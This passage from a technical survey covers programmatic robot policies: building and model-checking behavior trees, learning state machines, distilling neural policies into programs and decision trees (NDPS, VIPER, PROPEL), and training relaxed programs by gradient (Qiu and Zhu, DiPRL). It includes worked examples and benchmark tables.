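If the robot isn't holding the cube, "holding cube?" fails and the tree gets no further. The designer then replaces this condition with a subtree that grasps the cube. Grasping requires a free hand and a position near the cube. Colledanchise and Ögren's planning method automates this process and expands only conditions that have failed. If a new subtree would undo something that another part of the tree needs, the method moves the new subtree earlier in the tree. Like the planners Nilsson suggested for generating rules, the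 method depends on a correct description of what each action requires and achieves.

*Designing Behavior Trees From Goal-oriented Ltlf Formulas* (2023) builds a behavior tree from a goal written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. If the tree finishes successfully, the robot is guaranteed to have met the goal. Successful completion isn't guaranteed and depends on the planners or controllers that carry out the tree's actions.

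Behavior trees can also be built from demonstrations. One approach records the situation and the demonstrator's action at each moment, fits a decision tree to the records, and converts that to a behavior tree with the mapping above. Intera, the software Rethink Robotics released in 2017 for its industrial robots, builds a tree from a demonstration, and users can inspect any part of it and make adjustments. A demonstration in which nothing goes wrong contains no examples of recovery, so someone may have to add the branch for the dropped ball by hand.

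### Learning state machines

Jeevana Inala and colleagues (2020) developed a way to learn state machines that can handle longer tasks than those in training. One of their tasks is to drive a car out of a tight space between two parked cars. If the space is roomy, the car can reverse once, drive forward once and leave, but in a tighter one it has to go back and forth several times. A policy that has only memorized the maneuvers for the training spaces will run out of maneuvers, while a state machine can switch between "reverse" and "forward" as often as necessary.

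The loop is hard to find directly, so training alternates between a teacher and a student. The teacher, as Rajabpour and colleagues describe it, searches for a sequence of actions without any loops. In outline, it maximizes

```
reward  −  λ · (difference from what the student's machine would do)
```

where λ determines how much the difference matters. The student then groups similar parts of the teacher's sequences into states, which the method calls modes, and updates its policy. In the parking task, all the stretches of reversing might become one mode. With the new student in place, the teacher searches again.

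The second term matters because many high-reward sequences can't be represented by a small state machine. A teacher that turned the wheel by a different amount on each pass might leave the space just as quickly, but the student couldn't reduce those maneuvers to two repeated modes.

The number of possible transitions is also a problem for learning. *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (2021) notes that the complexity of state machines can grow quadratically with the number of states, making them hard to scale to complicated behavior. *Program Machine Policy* (2023) puts a whole human-readable program in each mode instead of a single action, so a machine with few modes can do more.

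### Model checking a tree

To model-check a tree, a tool first translates the tree and its surroundings into a transition system. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a set of states with some marked as starting states, a list of the moves each action allows, and a label on each state giving the facts true in it. For the ball robot, a crude model could distinguish five places for the ball (out of sight, in view, within reach, in the gripper, in the bin) and record whether the robot is at the bin, which gives at most ten states. The model also includes events that can happen between ticks, such as the ball falling out of the gripper.

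The designer then writes the specification in temporal logic. Three examples are

```
G ( approaching bin → ball in gripper )     true
F ( ball in bin )                           false
AG EF ( ball in bin )                       true, if a search can always succeed
```

G means "always" and F means "eventually". Both are operators of linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes single runs, so a formula holds only if every run satisfies it. The last formula uses computation tree logic (CTL), which can also express that something is possible. It means that from every state the robot can reach, there is at least one way for the ball to end up in the bin.

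The checker explores every state the system can reach. It rejects F (ball in bin) and returns a counterexample in which the robot repeatedly grasps the ball, sets off for the bin, loses the ball and goes back for it. The designer might change the robot or add the assumption that the ball doesn't fall every time. The top formula holds because the tree checks the gripper before it ticks "approach bin" and nothing in the model changes during a tick. On a real robot, the ball could fall a few milliseconds after the check.

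Biggar and Zamani's *A Framework for Formal Verification of Behavior Trees With Linear Temporal Logic* aimed to verify trees while keeping them modular. The framework supports only yes-or-no variables, so a designer has to replace a battery level with facts such as "battery low". Biggar, Zamani and Shames show in *On modularity in reactive control architectures, with an application to formal verification* (2020) that a tool can verify a modular structure one module at a time. *Enabling Behaviour Tree Verification via a Translation to BIP* turns each node into a small automaton and each edge into rules for how two automata interact, with a proof that the translation is correct. In *BT2Automata*, Matheu, Puranic and colleagues (2025) translate trees into automata with clocks, which they use to search for failures and construct controllers.

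*BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) supports numbers within fixed ranges and both kinds of temporal logic. It translates the tree for an existing model checker, nuXmv. It computes the result of a whole tick and makes it one transition, so the states contain only the variables' values and any random choices made during the tick. The more obvious translation makes every visit to a node a separate transition, which requires each state to record which node is active and what the leaves have returned.

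Serbinowska and colleagues compared the two translations on an artificial tree of adjustable size, with a limit of five minutes. The times are for a CTL property:

| Nodes in the tree | One transition per node visit | One transition per tick |
|---|---|---|
| 135 | 4.6 s | 0.06 s |
| 263 | 53 s | 0.11 s |
| 519 | over 5 min | 0.24 s |
| 2,055 | over 5 min | 2.2 s |

Checking an LTL property took longer, 154 seconds for the largest tree with one transition per tick. Checking time depends more on a tree's variables than on its number of nodes. The artificial tree has only a counter and one yes-or-no variable, so other trees with 2,000 nodes may be harder to check. A drone's tree with just over 30 nodes took 87 seconds, because the drone flies in a three-dimensional grid and the model has about 7.5 million reachable states.

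Serbinowska and colleagues rebuilt the drone's tree as closely as they could from the examples for another tool, BT2Fiacre. They found that the drone could fail to land with a critically low battery. When the battery was low but not yet critical, the tree started a maneuver, and a memory node kept resuming that maneuver and skipped the battery checks until it was done. The original specification didn't cover the battery, so nobody had looked for this fault. BT2Fiacre could express the battery property too, but it timed out on a simpler one, that the drone stays within its height limits. After Serbinowska and colleagues moved the memory nodes' information into ordinary variables, the number of reachable states fell to about 95,000 and the height check took half a second.

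Rebuilding a tree for another tool is difficult because libraries implement the same nodes differently. A plain sequence in PyTrees, the Python library that BehaVerify follows, checks all its children on every tick, whereas a plain sequence in the C++ library BehaviorTree.CPP resumes the running child. An earlier paper, also titled *BehaVerify* (2022), nevertheless calls the control nodes standardized. A robot running the ball tree would recover from dropping the ball under PyTrees but might drive on without it under BehaviorTree.CPP. This matters to users of ROS 2, the most widely used robot middleware, because its standard navigation software runs its trees on BehaviorTree.CPP. BehaVerify can export verified trees to ROS through PyTrees, and researchers have run them on underwater vehicles and quadcopters, but export to BehaviorTree.CPP is still planned. *A formal implementation of Behavior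 Trees to act in robotics* (2025) also offers automatic translation of trees into a formal model.

BehaVerify can check trees in which a neural network chooses the action, if the network's inputs have few enough possible values. Serbinowska and colleagues trained two networks to steer a drone around 22 obstacles on a 10-by-10 grid. The inputs are the positions of the drone and its goal, which have 10,000 combinations. The tool runs the network on each combination and stores the outputs in a table. One network matched all of its training data and the other matched 99.95 percent. The checker proved that the drone never hits an obstacle with either network, and that with the perfect network it always reaches its goal, unless the goal lies on an obstacle. For the other network, it found a run in which the drone stops permanently.

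## Learning a program by imitating a neural network

Neural networks are much easier to train than programs, so several groups first train a neural policy by ordinary reinforcement learning and then search for a program that chooses the same actions. The network serves as a teacher, often called an oracle, and the robot no longer needs it after the search.

### An easier target than reward

A search could instead try out programs and keep the ones that earn the most reward, but reward changes erratically from one program to the next because even a small edit can make a good driving program crash. A nearly correct program can also crash as early as an entirely wrong one, so a low reward is little help in deciding what to change. Each attempt also requires simulating a lap.

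A trained network provides an action for every recorded situation, so the search can compare the program with it directly:

```
distance  =  sum over recorded situations x of  ‖ program(x) − network(x) ‖
```

If the network steers by 0.3 in a bend and the program steers by 0.2, that situation adds 0.1 to the distance between them, whatever would happen later in the lap. Correcting one part of a program therefore tends to reduce the distance even if the car would still crash.

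Verma and colleagues tested how much imitating a network helps in their racing simulator. Without a network to imitate, their search found a program that took 2 minutes 7 seconds per lap on an easy track, CG-Speedway-1, about twice as long as the program it found with a network. On the harder Aalborg track, twelve hours of searching produced no program that could complete the race.

### Neurally directed program search

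Verma and colleagues call their method neurally directed program search. The teacher is a network that they trained with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions such as steering. The search then goes through these steps:

1. The network drives one lap, and the search records the sensor readings and the network's actions.
2. The search generates a pool of programs that imitate the network closely on these records, runs each in the simulator, and starts from the one with the highest reward. The final result depends heavily on this starting program.
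3. The current program drives a lap. For each situation it gets into, the search looks up what the network would have done and adds the pair to the records.
4. The search generates templates, which are programs with blanks in place of the constants. To get them, it blanks out the constants in the current program, deletes some of its parts and regrows them by the rules of the sketch, trying short versions first.
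5. For each template, Bayesian optimization looks for constants that minimize the distance. This technique fits a statistical model to the constants it has tried so far and uses the model to pick the next ones.
6. The closest program becomes the current one. If it earns more reward than its predecessor, the search returns to step 3. Otherwise it stops and outputs the predecessor.

Step 3 adds situations because a program that imitates the network imperfectly ends up in places where the network never goes. If the program drifts towards a wall, the network's lap contains no example of how to steer away. Without the added situations, the search found no program that could finish a lap on either track.

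The table gives average lap times over a three-lap race:

| Driver | CG-Speedway-1 | Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0:54.27 | 1:49.66 |
| Program from the full search | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
| Program without conditionals | 1:01.60 | 2:45.13 |
| Program found without a network | 2:07.09 | none in 12 hours |

The program is 13 percent slower than the network on the easy track, CG-Speedway-1, and 45 percent slower on Aalborg. Conditionals make almost no difference on the easy track but save six seconds on Aalborg. The search is supposed to choose the program with fewer conditionals when two lap times are within a second of each other, but the pedal program that Verma and colleagues print for CG-Speedway-1 still contains a conditional.

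The program steers more smoothly than the network and is less affected by faulty sensors. When Verma and colleagues made the engine-speed and position sensors fail half the time, the program drove 1,976 meters on the easy track before crashing, while the network drove 21 meters.

They also ran each driver on two tracks it hadn't trained on. The programs finished all four races, while the networks crashed in every one. On Ruudskogen, the network crashed 3,232 meters into a 3,274-meter lap. The programs drive more slowly, though, which by itself makes a crash less likely. Rajabpour and colleagues later challenged the comparison.

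Replacing a network with a program can lower performance even on simple tasks. In cart-pole, a cart moves left and right to keep a hinged pole upright. The network scored 197.5 out of 200, while the best program scored 183.2, below the 195 needed to count as solving the task. Verma and colleagues tuned this program's constants with an SMT solver, which did better than Bayesian optimization on tasks with only two or three possible actions.

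### VIPER and the cost of a mistake

The distance above gives the same weight to a mistake on a straight road as to one in a hairpin bend. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) gives an example of how harmful this can be. In a small version, a robot starts in the middle of a corridor. The teacher walks eight squares to the left and steps through a side door to a prize of 30. There is a prize of 29.5 at the right end of the corridor.

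Counting disagreements with the teacher favors a policy that earns nothing over one that earns 29.5. The first policy always goes left and agrees with the teacher on every square it visits except the one with the door, while the second always goes right and disagrees almost everywhere.

Bastani and colleagues' method, VIPER, weights each state by how much a mistake there could cost. It uses two quantities that many reinforcement learning algorithms compute anyway. V(s) is the total reward to expect from state s if the teacher stays in control. Q(s, a) is the reward to expect if the robot takes action a now and the teacher takes over afterwards. The weight is

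```
weight(s)  =  V(s) − min over actions a of Q(s, a)
```

Suppose that in cart-pole, V is 150 in two states. In one, the pole is upright, and even the worse action leaves an expected reward of 149, so the weight is 1. In the other, the pole is about to fall, and the worse action leaves only 10, so the weight is 140. With three or more actions, the weight can overstate the reward lost to a mistake, because it is calculated from the worst action even if the program would choose a less harmful one.

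VIPER's programs are decision trees. Each internal node compares one input with a threshold, and each leaf gives an action. Training repeats the following steps:

1. Run the teacher for a few games in the first round, and the latest tree in later rounds. Label every state with the teacher's action and add it to the data.
2. Draw a new training set from the data, picking each state with a probability proportional to its weight.
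3. Fit a tree to this set with CART, a standard algorithm that keeps splitting the data at the threshold that best separates the actions.

After a fixed number of rounds (80 for the video game Pong), VIPER returns the tree that did best in validation. If the teacher network outputs only a probability for each action, VIPER uses the logarithm of that probability as Q.

VIPER adapts an older algorithm, DAgger, which adds states in the same way but ignores Q. For a general version of the weighted method, Bastani and colleagues prove that the reward of the best policy it finds falls short of the teacher's by at most about T·ε, where T is the number of steps in an episode and ε is the average weighted training error. DAgger's bound has another factor, the most reward a single mistake can lose, which can be as large as T. The proof requires a convex training loss, roughly one where small improvements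 always lead to the minimum. The loss for decision trees isn't convex, so the guarantee doesn't cover the trees VIPER learns.

Those trees nevertheless did well:

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's reward | Teacher's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

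DAgger needed a tree of 7,967 nodes, ten times as many, to get a perfect score in Atari Pong. The Pong teacher plays from the screen image, but the tree receives the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as numbers, so a separate component has to extract them from the image.

The cart-pole tree is easy to read because it is a single "if" with two actions, but the tree for Atari Pong has 384 conditions and the one for half-cheetah has 4,878. Bastani and colleagues wanted trees that a tool can verify, and size matters less for verification than for reading. The perfect scores are averages over 50 to 100 games, so they don't rule out failures in other games. For example, a solver found a starting position from which the simplified-Pong tree loses.

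VIPER's trees can also be larger than necessary. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) confirms that VIPER's trees are much smaller than DAgger's but finds that they don't achieve the best possible tradeoff between size and performance. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends VIPER to several agents that act together.

### The distillation gap

The distillation gap is the performance lost when a program imitates its teacher imperfectly. In the Aalborg race it was 49 seconds per lap. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) argues that VIPER and a related method, which trains several trees for different regions of the state space, have the same problem, because the extracted policy performs poorly if a tree can't approximate the teacher well.

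Part of the problem is that the teacher learns without regard to what the program can express. A racing network may take a bend by combining readings from all 29 sensors in a way that no short program can copy. The closest program then imitates that strategy poorly, when a different strategy better suited to the language might have been faster. Searching longer doesn't help, because candidate programs are still judged by how closely they match the same teacher.

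Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, therefore let the teacher change along with the program. Their method, PROPEL, alternates between two steps:

1. *Update.* Keep the current program π fixed and add the output of a neural network f to it, scaled by a small number λ. The combined policy is h(s) = π(s) + λ·f(s). Train f by policy gradient, which estimates from trial runs how a small change in each weight would affect the reward and adjusts the weights accordingly.
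2. *Project.* Search for the program that best imitates h, using methods like the two above. Let this program run, record what h would do in the states it reaches, and search again with the larger set of examples. Then discard f and start the next update from the new program.

Programs with branches usually have no gradient to follow unless the branches are first made smooth. PROPEL avoids this by taking its gradient steps in the network. Because λ is small, h stays near the current program, so the next program needs to differ only slightly from the current one. Verma's dissertation also describes a weighted average of network and program, which should give the program more weight when the network is highly uncertain.

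### One projection by hand

Suppose the state s is a cart's signed distance from a mark, the action a is a push, and the language allows only programs of the form a = −k·s. The current program is a = −s. Training has produced the correction λ·f(s) = −0.5s³, which adds more push the farther the cart is from the mark. The combined policy is h(s) = −s − 0.5s³, and the cart has visited the states −1, 1 and 2.

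Projection looks for the k that minimizes the sum of squared differences between the program and h. For a line through zero, the formula is

```
k  =  − (sum of s·h(s)) / (sum of s²)  =  (1.5 + 1.5 + 12) / (1 + 1 + 4)  =  2.5
```

| State s | Combined policy h(s) | New program −2.5s | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 1 | −1.5 | −2.5 | 1 |
| 2 | −6 | −5 | 1 |

The new program misses by 1 in every state. It pushes too hard near the mark and not hard enough far away, and nothing ensures that it earns more reward than the old program.

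The result also depends on which states are in the data. If the cart had visited only −1 and 1, the best fit would have been a = −1.5s, which matches h in those two states but gives −3 instead of −6 at s = 2. A richer language that allowed conditionals could express "if |s| > 1.5 then −3s else −1.5s", which matches h in all three states.

### What PROPEL's bound guarantees

Verma and colleagues prove a bound on PROPEL's regret, which is how much worse its programs are than the best program in the language:

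```
average of J(π₁), …, J(π_T)  −  J(π*)   =   O( σ·√(1/T + ε) + β )
```

J is the expected cost of a policy, so lower is better. The programs π₁ to π_T come from T rounds of updating and projecting, and π* is the best program the language can express. The O means the bound holds up to a constant factor, and the left side is an expected value because training is partly random.

- σ measures the noise in the gradient estimates. Policy gradients are notoriously noisy, and in the worst case σ grows exponentially with the length of the task.
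- 1/T shrinks as the number of rounds increases.
- ε is the largest projection error, meaning the distance between the program that the search finds and the closest program that exists. It is zero in the cart example, because −2.5s is exactly the closest program for those three states, even though it misses h by 1.
- β is the bias of the gradient estimates, or how far off they are on average. One source is that PROPEL adjusts only the network, while the theory takes the gradient over all combinations of program and network.

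If ε is 0.01, the square root is 0.33 after 10 rounds and 0.14 after 100, but it never falls below 0.1. Only a better program search can lower that limit. The result is attractive mainly because errors don't accumulate from round to round. But the bound compares PROPEL with the best program, so it doesn't show how much restricting policies to the language reduces performance.

The proof assumes that J is convex in the space of policies, so a policy that averages the actions of two others must never have a higher cost than the average of their costs. Many robot tasks violate this assumption. For example, one policy may pass a tree safely on the left and another safely on the right, while their average drives into the trunk.

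The set of programs has to be convex too, but the average of two programs with five conditionals each may need ten conditionals. Verma and colleagues point out that allowing random mixtures of programs would solve this, although they return single programs in their experiments.

The bound on the projection error is also hard to guarantee. The racing search tries a limited number of templates and can get stuck when tuning constants, so nobody knows how far its result is from the closest program. Verma and colleagues derive a value for ε from the number of trial runs, but only if the imitation loss is convex. The full version of that result also assumes that the program changes smoothly with its constants, which isn't true of a program with hard branches.

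### PROPEL on five tracks

Verma and colleagues ran each method 25 times on five tracks with different random seeds. They recorded the best lap of a three-lap race in each run, and the table shows the median of these times in seconds. The times aren't comparable with those from 2018, which are averages. The percentages are the share of runs that crashed, and "crash" means more than half did. The "copied" columns show neurally directed program search and VIPER, which imitate the finished network.

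| Track | Network | Copied program | PROPEL program | Copied tree | PROPEL tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track | 78.8 (24%) | 108.3 (24%) | 93.7 (4%) | 83.6 (24%) | 78.3 (4%) |
| E-Road | 89.7 (28%) | 126.8 (28%) | 119.2 (4%) | 87.5 (28%) | 79.4 (4%) |
| Aalborg | 101.1 (40%) | 163.3 (40%) | 147.3 (12%) | 110.6 (40%) | 109.8 (16%) |
| Ruudskogen | crash (68%) | crash (68%) | 124.6 (16%) | crash (68%) | 118.8 (24%) |
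| Alpine-2 | crash (92%) | crash (92%) | 256.6 (16%) | crash (92%) | 236.0 (36%) |

PROPEL's programs close about half of the distillation gap on G-Track and about a quarter on Aalborg. Its trees are faster than its programs and beat the network on two of the three tracks that the network usually finishes. The copied programs and trees crash exactly as often as the network on every track, presumably because imitating a network that can't finish a lap doesn't produce a policy that can.

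PROPEL had an advantage, however, because it started from a hand-written controller, while the network learned from scratch. That controller never crashed but took 244 to 403 seconds per lap. When Verma and colleagues started PROPEL from trained networks instead, its programs crashed in 48 percent of runs on Aalborg, 68 percent on Ruudskogen and 92 percent on Alpine-2. The low crash rates on the harder tracks therefore depend on the hand-written controller. Lap times depend on it less, since the programs that started from networks were somewhat faster on E-Road and Aalborg.

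PROPEL narrowed the gap more on two small control tasks. In mountain car, where a weak engine has to rock a car up a hill, the network scored 97.2, a copied program 67.0 and PROPEL's program 95.6. In the pendulum task, where the policy has to swing a pendulum up, the network scored −133, a copied program −436 and PROPEL's program −188.

To test transfer, Verma and colleagues ran the policies from each track on the other four, which gives 20 combinations. PROPEL's programs finished at least half of their runs in 10 combinations, its trees in 5 and the networks in 2. In those 2, the networks were faster than the programs. No policy from another track reliably finished Alpine-2, although the 2018 program from Aalborg had completed a race there. That earlier success may have been partly luck, since the 2018 comparison doesn't report repeated runs.

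### Extraction by local search

All of these racing programs consist of PID controllers because the designers built that structure into the language. *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) describes a method that starts with general building blocks such as "add", "multiply", "greater than" and "if". Every function has a type, which specifies the kinds of values it takes and returns. "Greater than" takes two numbers and returns true or false, and "if" needs a true-or-false value as its condition. The search can therefore skip meaningless programs such as "if 0.5 then …".

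In each round, the search tries replacing the expression at each position in the current program with every correctly typed expression up to a certain depth. It keeps the program that most closely imitates the teacher. The old expression counts as a single building block, so the search can wrap it in a larger one. This lets programs grow over many rounds without a deep search in any one round. Twenty rounds at depth four take about as much computation as one round at depth five. The search is deterministic, so if a round brings no improvement, further rounds on the same data won't either.

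In the main experiment, the teacher was a small network that had learned to swing up a pendulum and balance it. After four rounds, the search found a program that can do both:

```
torque  =  x1 · cos(exp(sign(x3 − 1 + exp(x2)²)))
```

This is short, but hardly anyone could tell what it does by looking at it. It helps to notice that "sign" returns only 1 or −1 (or 0 in a borderline case), so the cosine has just two possible values, −0.91 and 0.93. The program is really a conditional:

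```
if  speed + exp(2·sin θ) > 1   then  −0.91·cos θ   else  0.93·cos θ
```

Here θ is the pendulum's angle from upright, x1 is its cosine and x2 is its sine. The paper swaps x1 and x2, but its hand-written controller makes sense only with the definitions used here. Near the top, cos θ is close to 1 and the condition is roughly "speed + 2θ > 0", so the program pushes against the direction in which the pendulum is leaning or falling. At the bottom, cos θ is −1 and the condition becomes "speed > 0", so the program pushes in the direction of the swing, which makes the pendulum swing higher.

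By round 56, the search had found a program that resembled the network more closely. The program scored only slightly better, but it had grown from 12 functions and arguments to 121.

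## Making programs differentiable so that gradients can train them

A program can be trained to imitate a neural network, but the network's strategy may be hard to express in the program's language. The alternative is to train the program directly on reward, using the gradient methods that train networks. These methods need a policy whose actions change only slightly when its parameters do. An ordinary "if" statement doesn't meet this requirement, because a tiny change in a parameter can switch it from one branch to the other. The choice of whether to include an "if" at all is also discrete. Relaxation replaces both with smooth approximations.

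### A smooth "if"

Take an invented robot that follows a line on the floor:

```
if  offset − c > 0   then  steer −1   else  steer +1
```

Suppose a program steers a robot hard left (−1) when its offset, the distance in centimeters to the right of the line, is greater than a constant c, and hard right (+1) otherwise. Training has to find c, which starts at 0. At an offset of 0.2, the robot steers hard left, and it still does so if c rises to 0.1. The gradient with respect to c is therefore zero, so it doesn't indicate whether to raise or lower c.

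The relaxed version runs both branches and mixes their results:

```
action  =  σ(offset − c)·(−1)  +  (1 − σ(offset − c))·(+1)          σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))
```

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a weight between 0 and 1. At an offset of 0.2, the left branch gets a weight of 0.55 and the right branch 0.45, so the robot steers by −0.10. Raising the threshold c from 0 to 0.1 changes the steering to −0.05, so the learner has a gradient it can use to adjust c.

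The mixture no longer behaves like the "if" written in the code, so a robot just right of the line now steers gently instead of hard. Shah, Zhan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Differentiable Programs with Admissible Neural Heuristics*, multiply the condition by a number β before applying the sigmoid. With β at 10, the robot steers by −0.76 at the same spot, and as β grows the mixture approaches the ordinary "if". But the gradient then shrinks to almost zero except close to the line.

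### A weighted sum of programs

The learner also has to choose the program's structure. Suppose the grammar is

```
E ::=  A   |   if B then A else E
```

where A is an action and B is a condition. Wherever an E appears, one of the two rules has to replace it. Qiu and Zhu (2022), in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Without Oracles*, give each rule r a trainable weight w and keep all the rules at once:

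```
E(s)  =  sum over rules r of   exp(w_r) / (exp(w_1) + exp(w_2) + …)  ·  r(s)
```

Here r(s) is the action that rule r produces in state s. The fraction, known as a softmax, turns the weights into probabilities that add up to 1. A rule can contain another E, so the formula applies again inside it until the program reaches a maximum depth. The result is a derivation tree that contains every program up to that depth. Its action is a weighted sum over all paths through the tree:

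```
action(s)  =  sum over paths of   P(path) · (branch weights in state s) · (action at the end of the path)
```

P(path) is the product of the rule probabilities along the path and is the same in every state, while the branch weights come from the sigmoids and change with the state.

For example, the line follower might have two candidate programs, "steer 0" and the conditional above. Weights of 0.4 and 0 give them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. When the robot is 3 centimeters right of the line, the conditional alone would steer by −0.91, so the tree steers by 0.4 × −0.91, or −0.36.

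The idea comes from work on labeled data. Shah and colleagues search for a program by filling in a partial one step by step. To judge a partial program, they put neural networks in place of its missing parts and train the program and networks together. Because networks are more flexible than code, the resulting error is roughly the lowest that any completed version of the program could achieve, so the search can postpone partial programs whose error is already high. One program they found recognizes when two laboratory mice are sniffing each other, with an accuracy of 0.87, compared with 0.89 for a recurrent neural network.

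*Differentiable Synthesis of Program Architectures* (Cui and Zhu, 2021) replaced this step-by-step search with a softmax over grammar rules, adapted from DARTS, a method that designs neural networks by mixing all the candidate operations and training the mixture. Qiu and Zhu then applied the softmax to reinforcement learning, where *Differentiable Architecture Search for Reinforcement Learning* (Miao, Song and colleagues, 2021) had already used DARTS to design networks rather than programs.

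### Training on reward alone

Qiu and Zhu's method takes these steps:

1. Build the derivation tree, with a maximum depth of 6 in the main experiments.
2. Let the tree control the robot, with some random noise added to its actions, and record the rewards.
3. Adjust the constants in the conditions and actions by policy gradient while the rule weights stay fixed.
4. Adjust the rule weights while the constants stay fixed, and return to step 2 until the reward stops improving.
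5. Extract one program by going down the tree from the root and keeping the likeliest rule at each point.
6. Train this program's constants further, starting from the values they had in the tree.

In one task, a simulated four-legged robot called Ant has to reach one of three goals in a cross-shaped maze. The actions are blends of four neural networks that already know how to walk up, down, left and right. The method found this program:

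```
if       c₁ + (weighted sum of 6 features) > 0    then   95% up + 5% left
else if  c₂ + (weighted sum of 6 features) > 0    then   95% left + 5% right
else                                                     13% down + 87% right
```

This is a soft version of Nilsson's rule lists. Step 5 selects the rules but leaves the sigmoids in place, so the finished program still mixes its three branches.

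The table shows the robot's final distance from the goal as a fraction of its starting distance, averaged over ten runs. The recurrent network combines the same ready-made skills, and the imitating program copies that network. The programs in the last column have no ready-made skills and compute their actions as weighted sums of sensor readings.

| Task | Program trained on reward | Recurrent network | Imitating program | Program without skills |
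|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, cross maze | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| Ant, random goal | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.95 |
| Half-cheetah, hurdles | 0.03 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Arm pushing a puck | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.36 |

The programs match the recurrent network on the Ant tasks and do better on the other two. Much of this performance comes from the neural skills, since without them the Ant barely gets closer to its goal. The hurdle task is a weak test of program structure, because one successful program has no conditions and always blends 95 percent "forward" with 5 percent "jump".

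Programs without ready-made skills do much better on standard locomotion tasks. On half-cheetah without hurdles, such a program scored 10,773, compared with 14,627 for a network, 3,569 for a program that imitated the network and 2,810 for a decision tree. On Walker2d, a two-legged robot, the program scored 5,178 and the network 4,752. Qiu and Zhu also tried PROPEL, but their implementation of it did little better than plain imitation.

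Because the candidate programs share most of their parts, running the whole tree takes only 2.3 milliseconds per decision on the Ant tasks, compared with 1.9 for a single program of depth 6. On three of the four tasks in the table, search and further training together took fewer simulated steps than training the final structure from scratch. In the maze, they took 8 million steps instead of 4 million.

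### What extraction throws away

The line follower shows how step 5 can fail. "Steer 0" has a probability of 0.6, so extraction keeps it and deletes the conditional, which did all the steering. Further training can change the 0 to another constant, but no constant brings the robot back to the line from both sides.

*DiPRL* reports such a failure on a task where the Ant walks to a random goal. On average, the relaxed tree ended up 1.84 units from the goal and the extracted program 3.05. Fine-tuning the program then used half of the training budget and only reduced the distance to 2.35.

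The paper also analyzes the loss mathematically. It treats the tree as picking a program at random at each step, with the probabilities from the softmax. If m is the total probability of the deleted programs, then

```
J(extracted) − J(relaxed)  =  1/(1 − γ) · average of  m · (Q_keep − Q_del)
```

J is the expected total reward, and γ makes later rewards count for less. Q_keep is the expected reward if a retained program chooses the next action and the relaxed policy chooses all later ones, and Q_del is the same quantity for the deleted programs. The average is over the states the extracted program visits. If the line follower's conditional is worth 3 points more than "steer 0" in a typical state and γ is 0.99, extraction loses 120 points (0.4 × 3 × 100).

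Cui and Zhu had already warned against picking the most likely rules, because candidate programs share parts in the tree and a rule's weight therefore partly reflects how well it works in combination with the other rules. Cui and Zhu instead search the trained tree for a good program.

### A penalty on undecided structure

DiPRL's remedy is to make the tree settle on one program during training, so that extraction has little left to delete. It measures how undecided the tree is by its entropy:

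```
H  =  − (p₁·log p₁ + p₂·log p₂ + …)
```

The p's are the probabilities of the candidate programs, and log is the natural logarithm. H is zero when one program has all the probability and largest when all are equally likely. In DiPRL's grammar, shown above, a program's depth determines its structure, so a maximum depth of 6 gives only six candidates.

A low entropy limits how much extraction can delete. H is an average of the values −log p, and the smallest of these belongs to the likeliest program, whose probability is p_max. An average can't be below the smallest value, so

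```
H  ≥  −log p_max
p_max  ≥  exp(−H)
m  =  1 − p_max  ≤  1 − exp(−H)
```

For two candidate programs, the numbers come out as follows:

| Probabilities | Entropy H | Bound on m | Actual m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| 0.98 and 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

In the second case, the line follower would lose 6 points instead of 120. The bound doesn't depend on how good the deleted program was.

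During training, DiPRL maximizes the reward minus α·(H − target), where H is an entropy. The coefficient α starts close to zero, so the tree can try different structures early on, and rises while H is above the target. The target is a tenth of the maximum entropy. On DoorKey, a small grid world in which the agent must fetch a key and unlock a door, this target gave a score of 0.95. A target of zero gave 0.61, probably because the tree sometimes settled on a poor program too early, and a target equal to the maximum entropy gave 0.19.

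The penalty addresses only one of the two changes made at extraction. In the *DiPRL* experiments, extraction also replaces the sigmoids with hard thresholds, which Qiu and Zhu's own programs don't have. On the hurdle task, the tree trained by their method had almost no entropy left, so extraction deleted almost nothing. The reward still fell from 250 to −849, which *DiPRL* attributes to the hard thresholds. The line follower has the same problem at an offset of 0.2, where its steering jumps from −0.10 to −1. DiPRL's own programs kept their scores on the tasks where the paper reports results before and after extraction, but the bound doesn't explain why.

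### Scores with hard conditions

*DiPRL* compares the methods on five tasks with a fixed list of actions. The scores are averages over three runs, and higher is better:

| Task | Network | VIPER tree | Qiu and Zhu's method | DiPRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −62.6 | −67.8 | −89.4 | −79.9 |
| MountainCar | −98.6 | −97.1 | −171.8 | −110.8 |
| DoorKey | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
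| LunarLander | 283 | 164 | 257 | 260 |

VIPER, which imitates the network, does better than DiPRL on Acrobot and MountainCar, so training without a teacher isn't always an advantage. A fifth method, which trains a decision tree directly with gradients, scored only 327 on CartPole and 0 on DoorKey.

For the tasks with continuous actions, the table gives the final distance to the goal, so lower is better. The three middle columns show Qiu and Zhu's method at successive stages.

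| Task | Network | Relaxed tree | Extracted | Fine-tuned | DiPRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, hurdles | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
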